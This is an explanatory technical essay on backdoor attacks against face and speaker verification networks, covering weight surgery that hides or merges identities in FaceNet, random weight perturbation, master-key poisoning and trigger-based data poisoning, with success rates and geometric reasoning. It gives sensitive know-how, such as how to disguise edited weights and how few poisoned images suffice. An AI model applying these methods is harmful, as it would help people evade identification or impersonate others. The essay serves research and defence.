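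Impersonation and false linkage require false matches between two people. In a Siamese network without a trigger, these matches work in both directions, so if the attacker can pass as the victim, the victim can also pass as the attacker.

### Benign accuracy and attack success rate

Researchers describe a backdoored network with two numbers:

benign accuracy = correct decisions on pairs the attack doesn't target ÷ all such pairs

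attack success rate (ASR) = targeted pairs that get the attacker's answer ÷ all targeted pairs

For evasion without a trigger, each targeted pair consists of two photos of one person, so the attack success rate is that person's false non-match rate. For impersonation, each targeted pair combines a photo of one person with a photo of another, and the attack success rate is the false match rate between those two people. If the backdoor has a trigger, only pairs in which the trigger appears count toward the rate.

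Zehavi and colleagues used nine-tenths of a target's photos to build the backdoor and the rest to measure the attack success rate (ASR), so the attack had to work on new photos. When they backdoored FaceNet to hide one randomly chosen person at a time, the average ASR was 97.41%. Benign accuracy on LFW fell only from 99.35% to 99.32%, or about two more errors in 6,000 pairs.

An attack success rate depends on the threshold, just as a false non-match rate does. A stricter threshold makes evasion easier and impersonation harder. The attack success rate should also be compared with the error rate before the attack, since a 10% success rate for evasion means little if the unmodified network already missed that person 8% of the time.

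Benign accuracy is, by definition, measured without the attack's targets. In these experiments, Zehavi and colleagues excluded everyone who appears in LFW from the list of possible targets. This is the right way to measure side effects on other people, but it also means the test could not have revealed the attack.

### How an average hides one person

Including the target in the test would hardly help if the tester looked only at the average. Suppose a network misses each of 10,000 people 1% of the time, and an attacker raises the rate for one of them to 97%. If everyone contributes the same number of mated pairs, the average FNMR becomes

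(9,999 × 1% + 97%) ÷ 10,000 = 1.0096%

The increase is about 0.01 percentage points, a tenth of the standard error of FaceNet's 99.35% score on LFW. Even a tester who knew that the clean network's FNMR was exactly 1% would need about 4 million independent mated pairs for the increase to reach two standard errors.

Impersonation is even easier to hide. With one photo each, 10,000 people form about 50 million non-mated pairs (pairs of photos of different people). At a false match rate of 1 in 10,000, about 5,000 of those pairs match. A backdoor that makes two people match each other adds one more. A backdoor that made one face match everybody would add almost 10,000 and be much easier to notice, but only if that face was in the test.

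A tester who checked the right person would easily see the fault. Ten photos of the hidden person form 45 mated pairs, of which about 44 would fail, whereas a clean network would usually fail on none or one. But the tester doesn't know whom to check, and usually doesn't have ten photos of everybody. In the company's test group of 1,000 employees, each with one mated pair, about ten pairs fail anyway, so an eleventh failure, from the hidden person, would look like the result of another bad photo.

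The company's test will miss an impersonation attack at the door if the impostor has never worked there, because all the test photos show employees and no test pair can combine the impostor with the victim. An ordinary test will also miss a backdoor that responds to a trigger, however many ordinary images it includes, because none of them contain the trigger.

NIST notes that poisoning which degrades a model indiscriminately usually shows up in accuracy tests and other standard performance metrics, because it lowers them a lot. It describes targeted poisoning, which changes the model's answers for only a few samples, as notoriously hard to defend against.

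### Why many backdoor results don't carry over

Much of the published evidence about backdoors in face recognition comes from classifiers that recognize only a fixed list of people. Of the eight earlier attacks Unnervik compares, five used only such classifiers, two were partly open-set and one was fully open-set. In Unnervik's experience, fixed-list classifiers train much faster and need less tuning, which makes them attractive for experiments.

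A closed-set classifier is easier to fool than a verification system, because the attacker's image only has to score higher for the victim than for anyone else on the list. To fool a verification system, the attacker needs an image whose embedding is close enough to the victim's reference to reach the threshold.

Suppose a trigger moves the attacker's embedding to 65° from the victim's axis and at least 80° from every other person's. The classifier then labels the attacker as the victim with near certainty, so the attack counts as a success. But the embedding's cosine with the victim's axis is only 0.42, below the passport example's threshold of 0.45. An actual photo of the victim is perhaps 40° from the axis, so the cosine with that photo would typically be about 0.42 × 0.77 ≈ 0.32, and the same network would reject the attacker.

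Attackers also have difficulty choosing a victim when they poison an embedding network. In a fixed-list classifier, they can target any name on the list, because the finished system will include it. An embedding network's training classes are discarded with its final layer, and the people the operator later enrols were probably not in the training data. A backdoor targeting person 37 in the training data won't get an attacker accepted if person 37 isn't in the gallery. Some attacks also need the final layer itself, because they use its outputs to reconstruct training images.

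Voth, Dane and colleagues (2025) found in *Effective Backdoor Learning on Open-Set Face Recognition Systems* that backdoors designed for fixed lists of identities worked in simple classification but did poorly in open-set recognition. In one case, they trained a FaceNet on 100 people, with a hat as the trigger, and tested it on the LFW dataset at a false match rate of 1 in 1,000. The network rejected 45% of ordinary pairs of images of the same person and failed to link the trigger to the target identity 72% of the time. No operator would install a network with error rates that high. Training on so few people probably caused some of the errors on ordinary pairs, though, so they don't measure the harm done by the backdoor alone.

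Embedding networks are still vulnerable despite these failures. Voth and colleagues went on to design a training loss that makes backdoors effective in open-set recognition, and other researchers have developed attacks that require different kinds of access. *An Overview of Backdoor Attacks Against Deep Neural Networks and Possible Defences* (2021) describes an attack on a Siamese verifier by Guo and colleagues, in which the attacker designs and trains the whole network. Le Roux and colleagues show that poisoning part of the training data can be enough if an insider later enrols while wearing the trigger. In Zehavi and colleagues' work, the attacker needs only the finished network, some photos of the targets and the chance to edit one layer. This attacker can't influence the training or the gallery, and doesn't know the threshold or who will be enrolled.

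## Changing the last layer so that the system errs on chosen people

This attack uses a short calculation to change the weights of one layer. Zehavi and colleagues, who released their paper in January 2023 and revised it in June 2024, call the method weight surgery and use it to plant two kinds of backdoor, neither of which needs a trigger.

The first backdoor creates a "shattered class", where a class is one person. After the attack, two different photos of that person no longer match, as if each showed someone new. This backdoor provides evasion and unlinkability.

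The second backdoor, "merged classes", makes two people match each other, for impersonation or false linkage.

Both definitions also require that match rates among all other people stay about the same. This condition doesn't cover pairs that combine a target with an outsider, and Zehavi and colleagues report no results for such pairs. An attack that shatters one person would therefore still count as a complete success if that person occasionally matched an outsider.

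### What the attacker needs

Zehavi and colleagues deliberately give their attacker little more than the finished network and some photos of each target. With no photos of other people, the attacker can't measure the side effects. The attacker does no training and adds no layers or neurons. Once the operator has installed the network, the attacker can't access it again or control how the targets look or how the camera captures them.

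The method requires the network's last layer to be linear, which means that each output is a weighted sum of the inputs. Many layers inside a network also replace negative outputs with zero, but designers rarely do this to the embedding, because it would leave only one in 2⁵¹² of the possible directions. After its last layer, FaceNet applies batch normalisation, which rescales each number. The scale is fixed in a finished network, so this step is linear too.

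### Removing one direction

The sphere of embeddings can be pictured as a globe, with the centre of one man's cone at the north pole and his photos around it. Setting every point's height to zero flattens the globe onto the plane of the equator. Two of his photos that were close together on opposite sides of the pole now lie in opposite directions from the globe's centre. The system compares only directions, so it treats them as very different. If another person's photos lie near the equator, they have little height to lose and stay close together.

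Flattening is a projection. If c is the arrow of length 1 that points to the centre of the man's cone, the operation replaces every embedding y with

y − (y · c) c

which subtracts the part of y that lies along c.

As a toy example of the effect, suppose each photo's embedding lies 30° from the centre of its person's cone. The embedding then has a component of length cos 30° ≈ 0.866 along the centre and one of length sin 30° = 0.5 perpendicular to it. Also suppose that all the other directions involved are perpendicular to each other, as random directions in 512 dimensions nearly are, and that the threshold is a squared distance of 1.1, as in the passport example.

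Two photos of the man share only the part along the centre. Their cosine is 0.866² = 0.75 and their squared distance is 2 × (1 − 0.75) = 0.5, so they match. The projection leaves only the sideways parts, which are perpendicular, so the cosine falls to 0 and the squared distance rises to 2, the same as for two strangers.

One rule covers this case and several later ones. If two embeddings have the same component h along the removed direction, the projection leaves the gap between their tips unchanged but shortens both arrows to √(1 − h²). Scaling the arrows back to length 1 then magnifies the gap:

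new squared distance = old squared distance ÷ (1 − h²)

For the man's photos h is 0.866, so the new squared distance is 0.5 ÷ 0.25 = 2.

The attacker doesn't know the exact centre, so they estimate it by averaging the embeddings of the photos they have. The estimate can be fairly rough. In the toy case, the average of ten photos points about 10° away from the true centre, and removing that direction still puts two new photos about 1.8 apart. Using a single photo as the centre would still put them 1.14 apart, just over the threshold.

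### Joining two people

Suppose a traveller wants to use another person's passport. Let a be the centre of the traveller's cone and b the centre of the passport owner's, with a and b perpendicular. This time the attacker turns the globe until a and b are on the same meridian, a at 45° north and b at 45° south. Flattening the globe then removes the direction a − b, which moves both centres to the same point, halfway between them.

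The halfway point is closer to the middle of the globe than either centre was. Its distance from the middle is 1/√2 ≈ 0.707, so the part of each photo that lies along its centre shrinks from 0.866 to about 0.612. The sideways part keeps its length of 0.5. A photo of the traveller and one of the owner now have a cosine of

0.612² ÷ (0.612² + 0.5²) = 0.375 ÷ 0.625 = 0.6

and a squared distance of 0.8, compared with 2 before the attack. That is a match.

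However, the merged cone is wider than the two original ones. By the rule above, with h = 0.612, two photos of the traveller also move apart, from 0.5 to 0.8. Zehavi and colleagues calculate that the squared distance doubles, which holds for photos very near the centre, but at 30° from the centre it grows by a factor of 1.6.

A second linear operation corrects this by stretching the space along the direction of the halfway point. A factor of √2 brings the shrunken part back from 0.612 to 0.866. The cosine returns to 0.75, and every pair of photos from the two people is 0.5 apart, the same distance as if all the photos showed one person.

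| Squared distance in the toy case | Unedited network | After the projection | After projection and stretch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two photos of a shattered man | 0.5 | 2 | Not used |
| Traveller and passport owner, merged | 2 | 0.8 | 0.5 |
| Two photos of the traveller, merged | 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.5 |

The stretch matters more for people whose photos vary a lot. At a threshold of 1.1, merging two people without it works only if their photos lie within about 38° of their centres. With it, the limit is about 48°, the same as for ordinary photos of one person. A stronger stretch would narrow the merged cone further and raise the attack success rate, but it would distort everyone else's embeddings more. Zehavi and colleagues therefore stretch only enough to restore the centres to their original length. The stretch factor is √2 when the two cones are perpendicular, and smaller when the two people resemble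 each other.

In the last row of the table, the traveller and the passport owner both still match their own photos, so neither has any reason to complain about the gate.

### Why almost nobody else is affected

The squares of the 512 components of a length-1 embedding add up to 1, so for a person unrelated to the attack, the squared component along any one direction averages 1/512, or about 0.2%. With h² = 1/512, the rule increases the squared distance between two photos of that person from 0.5 to about 0.501. For photos of two different uninvolved people, the removed components are small and unrelated, and removing them typically changes the cosine by around 0.002.

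On a real globe, with only three dimensions, h² would average one third, and the same two photos would move from 0.5 to 0.75. To make the geometry visible, Zehavi and colleagues used a network that represents each image of a handwritten digit by three numbers. When they removed the direction of one digit, its images scattered all around a circle, while the other nine digits stayed in fairly compact groups. The method worked even with three dimensions, and 512 dimensions leave far more room.

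Among other people, the change affects the target's look-alikes most. Suppose the centre of someone's cone has a cosine of 0.45 with the removed direction, right at the match threshold. Their photos then have an h of about 0.39, and the squared distance between two of them rises from 0.5 to 0.59, which is still easily a match.

### Writing the change into the weights

In the open-source FaceNet, the last layer multiplies its input features by a weight matrix, W. A projection is also a matrix, a 512 × 512 one called P. The attacker replaces W with the precomputed product PW, so the edited network has the same layers, number of weights and speed as before.

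The attacker can avoid leaving a conspicuous row of zeros in the weight matrix. Zehavi and colleagues rotate the space so that the unwanted direction becomes the first coordinate, set that coordinate to zero and rotate everything back, which spreads the change over the whole matrix. A mathematical check of the matrix can still find the change unless the attacker takes further steps to disguise it. For one shattered person, changing the weights takes fewer than two million multiplications, or well under a second on an ordinary laptop.

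### The results on FaceNet

Zehavi and colleagues tested the method with two sets of FaceNet weights, one trained on VGGFace2 and the other on CASIA-WebFace. They measured benign accuracy on LFW and on its look-alike version, SLLFW. The targets came from Pins Face Recognition, a collection of celebrity photos. For each setting, they ran 100 attacks, ten on each of the test's ten folds. Every attack started from the unedited network, with randomly chosen targets and a new random split of their photos between building and testing the backdoor. The table gives the averages.

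| Weights trained on | Test | Accuracy before | Accuracy after shattering | Shattering ASR | Accuracy after merging | Merging ASR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGGFace2 | LFW | 99.35% | 99.32% | 97.41% | 99.30% | 94.82% |
| CASIA-WebFace | LFW | 98.30% | 98.33% | 97.67% | 98.33% | 89.73% |
| VGGFace2 | SLLFW | 94.85% | 94.69% | 99.48% | 94.66% | 77.48% |
| CASIA-WebFace | SLLFW | 92.75% | 92.68% | 99.53% | 92.74% | 67.52% |

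The largest drop in accuracy was 0.19 percentage points, or about 11 more errors in 6,000 pairs. In two settings accuracy rose by 0.03 points, or about two pairs, which is almost certainly noise.

The paper's tables don't give the unedited network's error rate on the targets, so readers can't subtract the failures that would have happened anyway. There were probably few, because the network's 99.35% accuracy on LFW means its FNMR there can't exceed 1.3%, and the targets are celebrities much like the people in LFW. The averages could hide more than this, since an ASR of 94.82% for merging might mean either that nearly every pair of people merged about equally well or that most merged perfectly and a few hardly at all.

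Zehavi and colleagues also tested people they expected to be hard to hide. They picked the ten celebrities with the most photos in the Pins collection, reasoning that face networks learn largely from such pictures and should recognize these faces best. The attack hid them one at a time, with success rates between 97.02% and 98.31%, about the same as for randomly chosen targets.

Even the highest of these rates leaves a wanted man some risk. Suppose each camera he passes compares one image with his watchlist photo, the comparisons are independent, and the ASR is 97.41%. He has a 23% chance of at least one match after ten cameras and a 73% chance after 50. This is poor protection for someone who crosses a city every day, though the unedited network would probably have caught him at the first camera. A person who wants a second identity card needs to get past only one search.

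To test merging, the researchers chose four pairs of people who look nothing alike, including Morgan Freeman and Scarlett Johansson, and Rihanna and Jeff Bezos. The success rates were between 98.14% and 98.47%, higher than the 94.82% average for random pairs, so looking different evidently does not protect two people from being merged. Geometrically, success depends largely on how tightly each person's own photos cluster, and these celebrities' photos may cluster more tightly than most.

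### What a stricter threshold changes

The success rate of shattering is two percentage points higher on SLLFW than on LFW, while that of merging is 17 to 22 points lower. These differences come from SLLFW's stricter threshold, which the researchers also applied to the targets' photos.

In the toy case, lowering the threshold from 1.1 to 0.7 has opposite effects on the two backdoors. Ordinary photos of one person, at a distance of 0.5, still match. Photos of two merged people, at 0.8, no longer match unless the attacker has also stretched the space. The shattered man's photos, at 2, are even further from matching.

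Zehavi and colleagues attribute the lower success rate on SLLFW to the widening of the merged cone. The stretch should reverse most of that widening, but they don't say whether they used the stretch in their published merging results. If they didn't, an attacker who uses it could do better than 77.48%.

An operator may be able to weaken merging by using SLLFW instead of LFW to choose the threshold. This is easy to do but doesn't solve the problem, because an impostor who gets through 77% of the time will almost always succeed within two attempts, if the attempts are independent. The stricter threshold also rejects more honest people and makes a shattered person harder to recognise.

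A border agency would use a much stricter threshold than either test, perhaps one with an FMR of 1 in a million. Zehavi and colleagues don't report how often merging succeeds at such a threshold. It would succeed less often than on LFW, perhaps much less often, although FaceNet itself would also reject many honest travellers at that setting.

### Several backdoors in one network

An attacker can hide several people in the same network by repeating the procedure, each time computing the new target's centre with the current network and removing one more direction. Different attackers can also add backdoors independently. The first edit barely moves other people's cones, so someone who downloads the edited network finds what looks like an ordinary one and can edit it again without knowing about the first backdoor.

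Backdoors that an attacker installs by training are more likely to be lost when a second attacker modifies the same network than those made by projection in the last layer. Training on new data tends to make a network lose what it learned earlier, so the second attacker's training may erase the first attacker's backdoor. A projection removes information, and a later projection in another direction doesn't restore it.

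Zehavi and colleagues hid all ten of their celebrities in one network. Success rates ranged from 96.39% to 97.81%, and each celebrity's rate was at most 1.01 points lower than when only that person was hidden. Accuracy on LFW fell from 99.35% to 98.87%, or about 29 more errors in 6,000 pairs. Merging all four dissimilar pairs in one network gave success rates of 97.91% to 99.07% and an accuracy of 98.98%.

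A fall of half a point is still small, but an operator who knew the original network's score could notice it. The damage accumulates because removing the centres of ten cones also removes every combination of those ten directions. A person whose cone lies close to any such combination therefore gets a wider cone, even if they don't resemble any of the ten people.

Khan, Smith and Kulkarni (2026), in *WIP*, took this much further on the same kind of FaceNet while developing a way to detect the attack. When they merged 40 pairs of people in one network, benign accuracy fell from 99.8% to 89.8%, partly because more strangers matched each other. Shattering 40 people cost only about three points. (Their starting accuracy is higher than Zehavi and colleagues' 99.35%, so the two sets of figures aren't directly comparable.)

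The damage would be much smaller if face embeddings were spread evenly over all 512 directions. Removing 40 directions would then take away about 8% of an embedding's squared length, and the score for two photos of an uninvolved person would move only from 0.5 to 0.54. Real embeddings are probably less evenly spread, so the 40 directions the attacker removes hold a larger share of the squared length for many people.

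Shattering also starts to fail when there are very many targets. Khan and colleagues show a network with 57 attacked people in which the distances between a shattered person's photos have drifted back towards the normal range, and the network recognises some of them again. An attacker who wants to stay unnoticed therefore has good reason to target only a handful of people. This limit protects the public from mass concealment, but it doesn't hinder a criminal who needs to hide only one person.

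### An earlier attack by trial and error

Weight surgery had a predecessor that also edited a finished network and also worked on natural photos. Dumford and Scheirer (2018), in *Backdooring Convolutional Neural Networks via Targeted Weight Perturbations*, set out to make one chosen impostor pass as one chosen user. They didn't work out which weights to change. They searched for them at random:

1. Choose a layer and a random 1% of its weights.
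2. Add random amounts to those weights, many times over, to get many altered versions of the network.
3. Test each version on about 10,000 images.
4. Keep the version in which the impostor passes most often, provided that accuracy on everyone else has fallen by less than 1.5 points. Then start again from that version with another 1% of the weights.

One test of this attack used a ResNet-50 network, which turns each face into an embedding of 2,048 numbers. The system had 500 enrolled people, each represented by the average embedding of 100 photos, and was 88.7% accurate before the attack. The search changed weights in the network's first layer because that layer had been the easiest to exploit in a trial on handwritten digits.

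Of 150 impostor-victim pairs, 15% met the researchers' standard for success, which required the impostor to pass at least 40% of the time. A few impostors passed as often as 75% of the time. In another 23% of the pairs, the impostor passed between 15% and 40% of the time, and in the remaining 62%, less than 15% of the time. Each pair needed 300 to 400 rounds of testing, and a couple of hundred rounds took 12 to 18 hours on graphics processors. The results don't establish that the right settings would work for every pair, although Dumford and Scheirer were confident that they would.

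Zehavi and colleagues give an average success rate of about 37% for the earlier attack and 94.82% for merging. The 37% overstates the earlier attack's success, because the averages that Dumford and Scheirer report leave out every pair that stayed below 15%. The two rates also aren't directly comparable, because the networks and thresholds differ and an average of 100 photos is a steadier target than a single passport picture.

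The gap is still too large for those differences to explain, and the geometry accounts for most of it. A change to the first layer passes through dozens of later layers before it reaches the embedding, so nobody can predict which two faces it will bring together. The attacker has to test the change and needs photos of many other people to find out what else it has broken. Only a distance formula follows the last layer, so the attacker can calculate the effect of an edit there before making it. Such an edit is also easier to pass off as ordinary retraining.

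Random search applies to more kinds of networks, since it doesn't require a linear last layer and works on ordinary classifiers as well as embedding networks.

Dumford and Scheirer also assumed a different route, in which the attacker breaks into the computer that runs the system and alters the network already in use there. Weight surgery would also suit this attacker, because it hardly moves other people's embeddings, so their stored templates keep working. In the toy case, the match threshold is 1.1. A new photo of the shattered man has a squared distance of 2 from the template that the unedited network made of him, so it fails to match. Once the attacker has applied the stretch, a new photo of the traveller is 0.94 from the passport owner's old template, which is still a match. The attacker could therefore replace the network file without changing the gallery of stored templates.

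### Other networks and real cameras

All the FaceNet results come from a single design. Zehavi and colleagues chose it because, in late 2022, it had the best LFW score of any published, peer-reviewed method, though the design was already several years old. Their two sets of weights differ only in the training data. Khan and colleagues also used FaceNet when they repeated the attack, so their work confirms that the method can be reproduced but doesn't test it on other networks.

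The photos used to build and test each backdoor also came from the same collection of celebrity images, and were easier to match than those an operator would have. In a station, the watchlist photo might be a ten-year-old portrait and the probe a blurred frame from a ceiling camera. This would help someone who wants to stay hidden, because such pairs often fail to match even on an unmodified network, but it would hinder an impostor, whose photos would lie further from the centre that the attacker had calculated. The experiments compared pairs of stored images. They did not include live camera captures, liveness checks or gallery searches.

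Whether newer networks are equally easy to edit depends on how they use their dimensions. A reader commenting on *Manipulating Weights in Face-Recognition AI Systems* (2023), a Schneier on Security blog post about the attack, asked how anyone can know that an untouched network isn't already a projection of something richer, which would make it confuse things that are distinct in the world. *Variance Dichotomy in Feature Spaces of Facial Recognition Systems* (Bowditch, Paterson and colleagues, 2025) partly answers this for several leading face networks. It reports that their embeddings lie close to a lower-dimensional subspace, leaving the remaining directions almost unused.

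This makes weight surgery less effective, likely in part because a scattered cone needs many directions to spread across. If the embeddings effectively used only 20 directions, the cosine between two random ones would typically be about 0.22, positive or negative, instead of 0.044, and a shattered person's photos would pass a cosine threshold of 0.45 by chance about 2% of the time. Removing a direction would also take away an average of 5% of the squared length of an uninvolved person's embedding, instead of 0.2%. But Bowditch and colleagues consider the property only a weak defence and describe how an attacker can overcome it.

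## Poisoning the training of the network

An attacker who can influence training doesn't have to find weights whose effect they can predict, as they would when editing a finished network. Training adjusts the weights to fit the answers given in the training examples, even if those answers are false.

Attackers can poison training with very different levels of access. A company that trains a network for a client chooses the images, the labels and the loss. Someone who only contributes to a public dataset chooses a few images and labels, while an honest trainer controls everything else.

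| Attack | What the attacker changes | Result | Access needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Master key | Some of the training pairs | One person's face matches everyone | The whole training run |
| Universal voice | Some of the recordings, and the loss | One person's recordings match every speaker | The whole training run |
| Trigger with a special loss | Some of the images, and the loss | The network links a trigger to one identity | The whole training run |
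| Trigger from poisoned data alone | Some of the images and labels | Anyone wearing the trigger matches an insider who enrolled with it | Part of the training data, and an insider at enrolment |
| Backdoor in the face detector or liveness check | Training data for that network | As in the row above, although the embedding network is clean | Part of that network's training data, and an insider at enrolment |

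### One face that matches everyone

In *A Master Key Backdoor for Universal Impersonation Attack against DNN-based Face Verification*, Guo, Tondi and Barni (2021) trained a Siamese network to accept one chosen person as a match for anybody. That person can claim any identity in the gallery and usually pass. The attacker doesn't need to know who is enrolled, and people who enrol after the training are equally vulnerable.

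The network has a learned head, as Koch's does. Each branch is the open-source FaceNet without its last layer and turns a face into 1,792 features. The head takes the absolute differences between the two sets of features, passes them through two fully connected layers and outputs a match probability. A probability above 0.5 counts as a match.

Guo and colleagues froze the branches and trained only the head, on more than 20 million pairs from VGGFace2. They first removed 564 people who also appear in LFW or in YouTube Faces, a collection of video clips, so no one in the tests appeared in the training data. They poisoned 1%, 2% or 3% of the pairs by using an image of the attacker as one of the two images and labeling the pair "match", whoever was in the other image.

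Each of the three researchers played the attacker in turn. They used ten photos of the attacker for training and three new ones for the test, with different cameras, lighting and poses. Each test photo was compared with one photo of each of LFW's 5,749 people, and with one video frame of each of 1,595 people from YouTube Faces. The table gives the range over attackers and photos. (The YouTube results are for one attacker only.)

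| Poisoned share of pairs | Accuracy on LFW | ASR on LFW, one attempt | ASR on LFW, three attempts | Accuracy on YouTube Faces | ASR on YouTube Faces, one attempt |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 94.5% | 0.6–1.8% | 1.5–2.7% | 85.9% | 2.6–3.2% |
| 1% | 93.5–94.3% | 56–79% | 84–86% | 85.9% | 68–83% |
| 2% | 93.1–94.3% | 82–97% | 95–99% | 85.7% | 90–98% |
| 3% | 93.2–94.4% | 85–98% | 99% | 85.7% | 91–99% |

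The lowest success rate in the last row for LFW was 85%, for a photo taken from the side. Most of that attacker's training photos were frontal, so more varied photos would probably have raised the rate.

The head can single out one face even though it receives only differences, probably because the attacker's face has unusually high or low values for some of the 1,792 features. The differences in those features are then large whoever the other person is, and the head's first layer, with 4,096 outputs, is large enough to detect that combination. Some pairs of strangers will produce the same combination by chance, which may be why accuracy on LFW fell by up to 1.4 points.

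An operator without a clean version for comparison wouldn't notice that drop, but might well notice that the network is poor. Even the clean version made about 330 errors on LFW's 6,000 pairs, while FaceNet with a plain distance threshold made 39. Guo and colleagues report results only for a threshold of 0.5, so it isn't clear how often the attacker would pass at the much lower false match rate a border agency would demand.

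The backdoor is also easy to remove for someone who knows where it is. Because the branches were frozen, the backdoor is entirely in the head. An operator could remove it by discarding the head and comparing the branches' outputs by cosine similarity, which would probably also improve accuracy.

The attack suits verification better than a gallery search. At the company door that works without cards, the attacker's face would match nearly all 2,000 templates at once. This would open the door, but a simple check on the number of matches would expose the attack.

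### One voice that matches everyone

*A Universal Identity Backdoor Attack against Speaker Verification based on Siamese Network* (2023) describes a similar attack on a system without a learned head. The network turns each recording into an embedding of 256 numbers. The system averages the embeddings of a speaker's enrolled recordings and accepts a new recording if the cosine similarity between its embedding and that average exceeds a threshold.

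The attacker trains the whole network. In the more successful version, the loss has an extra term that pulls the attacker's recordings towards the averages of other speakers. The researchers tried it on TIMIT, which contains sentences read by 630 Americans, and VoxCeleb, which contains noisy speech from YouTube.

| Test | EER before | EER after | ASR before | ASR after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TIMIT | 4.3% | 4.5% | 2.5% | 92.0% |
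| VoxCeleb | 12.0% | 14.4% | 4.0% | 87.4% |

The tests behind these success rates favored the attacker. An attack counted as a success if any one of several recordings passed, and the recordings were the same ten that the researchers had used in training. An attacker would therefore have to play back a recording, which a liveness check is supposed to catch. When training used randomly chosen recordings of the attacker instead of a fixed set, the success rate was still 91.0% on TIMIT but fell to 74.8% on VoxCeleb.

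An EER of 12% is also very high for a security system. The TIMIT result is more worrying because the network stayed almost as accurate as before.

### Why the same idea failed on face networks

Le Roux and colleagues tried to build a universal match into five face networks trained with SphereFace, CosFace or ArcFace losses. The match relied on a trigger instead of one person's face, so anyone wearing the trigger was supposed to match ordinary people who had enrolled without it.

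The success rate never exceeded 15.2% and was usually far lower. On LFW, no network got above 0.9%. The highest rates tended to come from networks that had trained badly. In some attempts, Le Roux and colleagues also changed the loss to pull the embeddings of triggered faces towards those of ordinary ones, but this extra access didn't solve the problem either.

One paper reports success rates of up to 99% for a face, another reports 92% for a voice, and a third reports at most 15.2%. Geometry can explain much of the difference. The explanation below is based on the definition of a cosine, and none of the three papers tests it.

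Suppose k templates are all perpendicular to one another, as random directions in 512 dimensions nearly are. Let θ₁ to θ_k be the angles between them and the attacker's embedding. By Pythagoras, the squared cosines can't add up to more than 1:

cos²θ₁ + … + cos²θ_k ≤ 1

If the attacker matches all k templates at a threshold t, each squared cosine is at least t². Then k × t² ≤ 1, so

k ≤ 1/t²

At the passport example's threshold of 0.45, the limit is 1/0.45² ≈ 4.9, or four templates. An equal mix of four templates has a cosine of 0.5 with each and matches them all, while an equal mix of five has a cosine of 0.447 with each and matches none. Four templates are 0.2% of the company's gallery of 2,000. Le Roux and colleagues list thresholds mostly between 0.58 and 0.67. Read as cosines, which is how the paper defines its matching rule, these allow only two templates.

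A learned head has no such limit, because it can accept embeddings that point in different directions. The head in the master-key attack can accept any pair whose differences contain the attacker's mark.

The speaker network does use a cosine, so it looks like a counterexample. But the limit assumes perpendicular templates, and an attacker who trains the whole network can change that. Suppose every two templates have a cosine of c instead of 0. The best single embedding then has a cosine of

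√(c + (1 − c)/k)

with each of k templates. If c = 0.10, it can match eight people at a threshold of 0.45 instead of four. Once c passes 0.2025, the limit disappears altogether. With c = 0.25, for example, an embedding that points in the templates' common direction has a cosine of at least 0.5 with every one of them. Two ordinary people still have a cosine of only 0.25 with each other, so they don't match, and the system seems to work.

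That could be what happened to the speaker network. Its loss pulled many speakers' averages and the attacker's recordings together, which would also draw the speakers somewhat closer to one another. The higher EER on VoxCeleb is consistent with this, but the paper doesn't report the angles or the threshold, so the explanation is a guess. Large-margin losses instead push different people apart, which may be why changing the loss didn't help Le Roux and colleagues much.

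Even without an attack, real face embeddings are not all perpendicular to one another. Embeddings of people of the same sex, age group and origin tend to lie closer together, so an embedding in a crowded region can match more templates than one in an empty region. A success rate of 15.2% would mean 152 matches in a gallery of 1,000, far more than the limit of two. Part of the excess may arise simply because the limit applies to one embedding, while different people wearing the same trigger have different embeddings, each of which can match a few templates of its own. The limit therefore only roughly explains why universal matching is hard with a fixed cosine threshold, and it doesn't guarantee that an attacker will fail.

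### A cone for the trigger

As a side effect of the failed attempt that mixed up the labels of triggered images, two different people who both wore the trigger matched each other 95.5% to 100% of the time. Training had gathered the triggered faces in a cone of their own, as if they all belonged to one person, instead of spreading them among everyone else's.

An attacker can use such a cone if somebody puts a template in it. An insider, such as a dishonest employee, can do this by enrolling while wearing the trigger, and anyone who later wears it will match the insider's template. Le Roux and colleagues call this an all-to-one attack. The attacker no longer has to guess at training time who will be enrolled.

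Getting an embedding network to learn the trigger is the hard part. Voth and colleagues used conventional backdoor methods to train four kinds of face network on 5 to 100 people. One of these networks was the FaceNet that failed to link a hat to its target 72% of the time. The table shows the error rates on LFW for another, an ArcFace network trained on 100 people with the same trigger.

| FMR | Ordinary mated pairs rejected | Trigger not linked to the target |
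|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | 5.2% | 0.0% |
| 1 in 100 | 19.7% | 4.0% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 41.0% | 26.4% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 57.4% | 49.0% |

At a false match rate (FMR) of 1 in 10, the backdoor appears to work perfectly. At 1 in 10,000, the rate the company wants for its door, the backdoor fails about half the time, and the network rejects more than half of honest employees. ArcFace was the easiest of the four to attack in this setting. At 1 in 1,000, the other three failed to link the hat to the target 61% to 86% of the time.

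As with FaceNet, the small training sets probably explain part of this. When the ArcFace network was trained on only five people, it rejected 97.9% of ordinary mated pairs at a false match rate of 1 in 1,000.

Voth and colleagues propose a loss they call Feature Stabilized Trigger Loss. Its two parts reward the network for behaving normally when there is no trigger and for giving the attacker's chosen answer when there is one. With this loss, they planted working backdoors in open-set face networks, using both digital and physical triggers. The attacker must control the loss as well as the data, so someone who can only add images to a public dataset can't carry out this attack.

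A related attack needs less training because it changes only FaceNet's last linear layer, the same layer that weight surgery edits. In *Backdoor Learning on Siamese Networks Using Physical Triggers*, Pang, Sun and colleagues (2024) retrained this layer to give correct embeddings for ordinary faces and, at the same time, to react to faces with a physical trigger. They report a success rate of 99% and a drop in benign accuracy of 0.001%. One pair in LFW changes accuracy by 0.017 percentage points, so the reported drop must be an average, come from a larger test or be a fraction printed as a percentage. Even if it is a fraction, the drop is only 0.1 percentage points, which few operators would notice.

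### Poisoned data are enough

Le Roux and colleagues showed that an attacker does not need to control the loss. They used standard training to fine-tune five ordinary face networks on a large public dataset in which some images carried a trigger and were labeled as one target identity. Whenever training succeeded, two different people wearing the trigger matched each other essentially every time, and accuracy on clean faces stayed about the same.

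The attack also needs few poisoned images. The next table shows the results of reducing the share of poisoned images for one network, MobileFaceNet, with a small square patch as the trigger. Each training step used a batch of 1,024 images. The last column gives the range over seven test collections.

| Poisoned share of images | Poisoned images per batch, on average | ASR |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 10 | 100% |
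| 0.005 | 5 | 99.9–100% |
| 0.001 | 1 | 96.1–99.3% |
| 0.0005 | 0.5 | 99.5–100% |
| 0.0001 | 0.1 | 0.4–4.2% |

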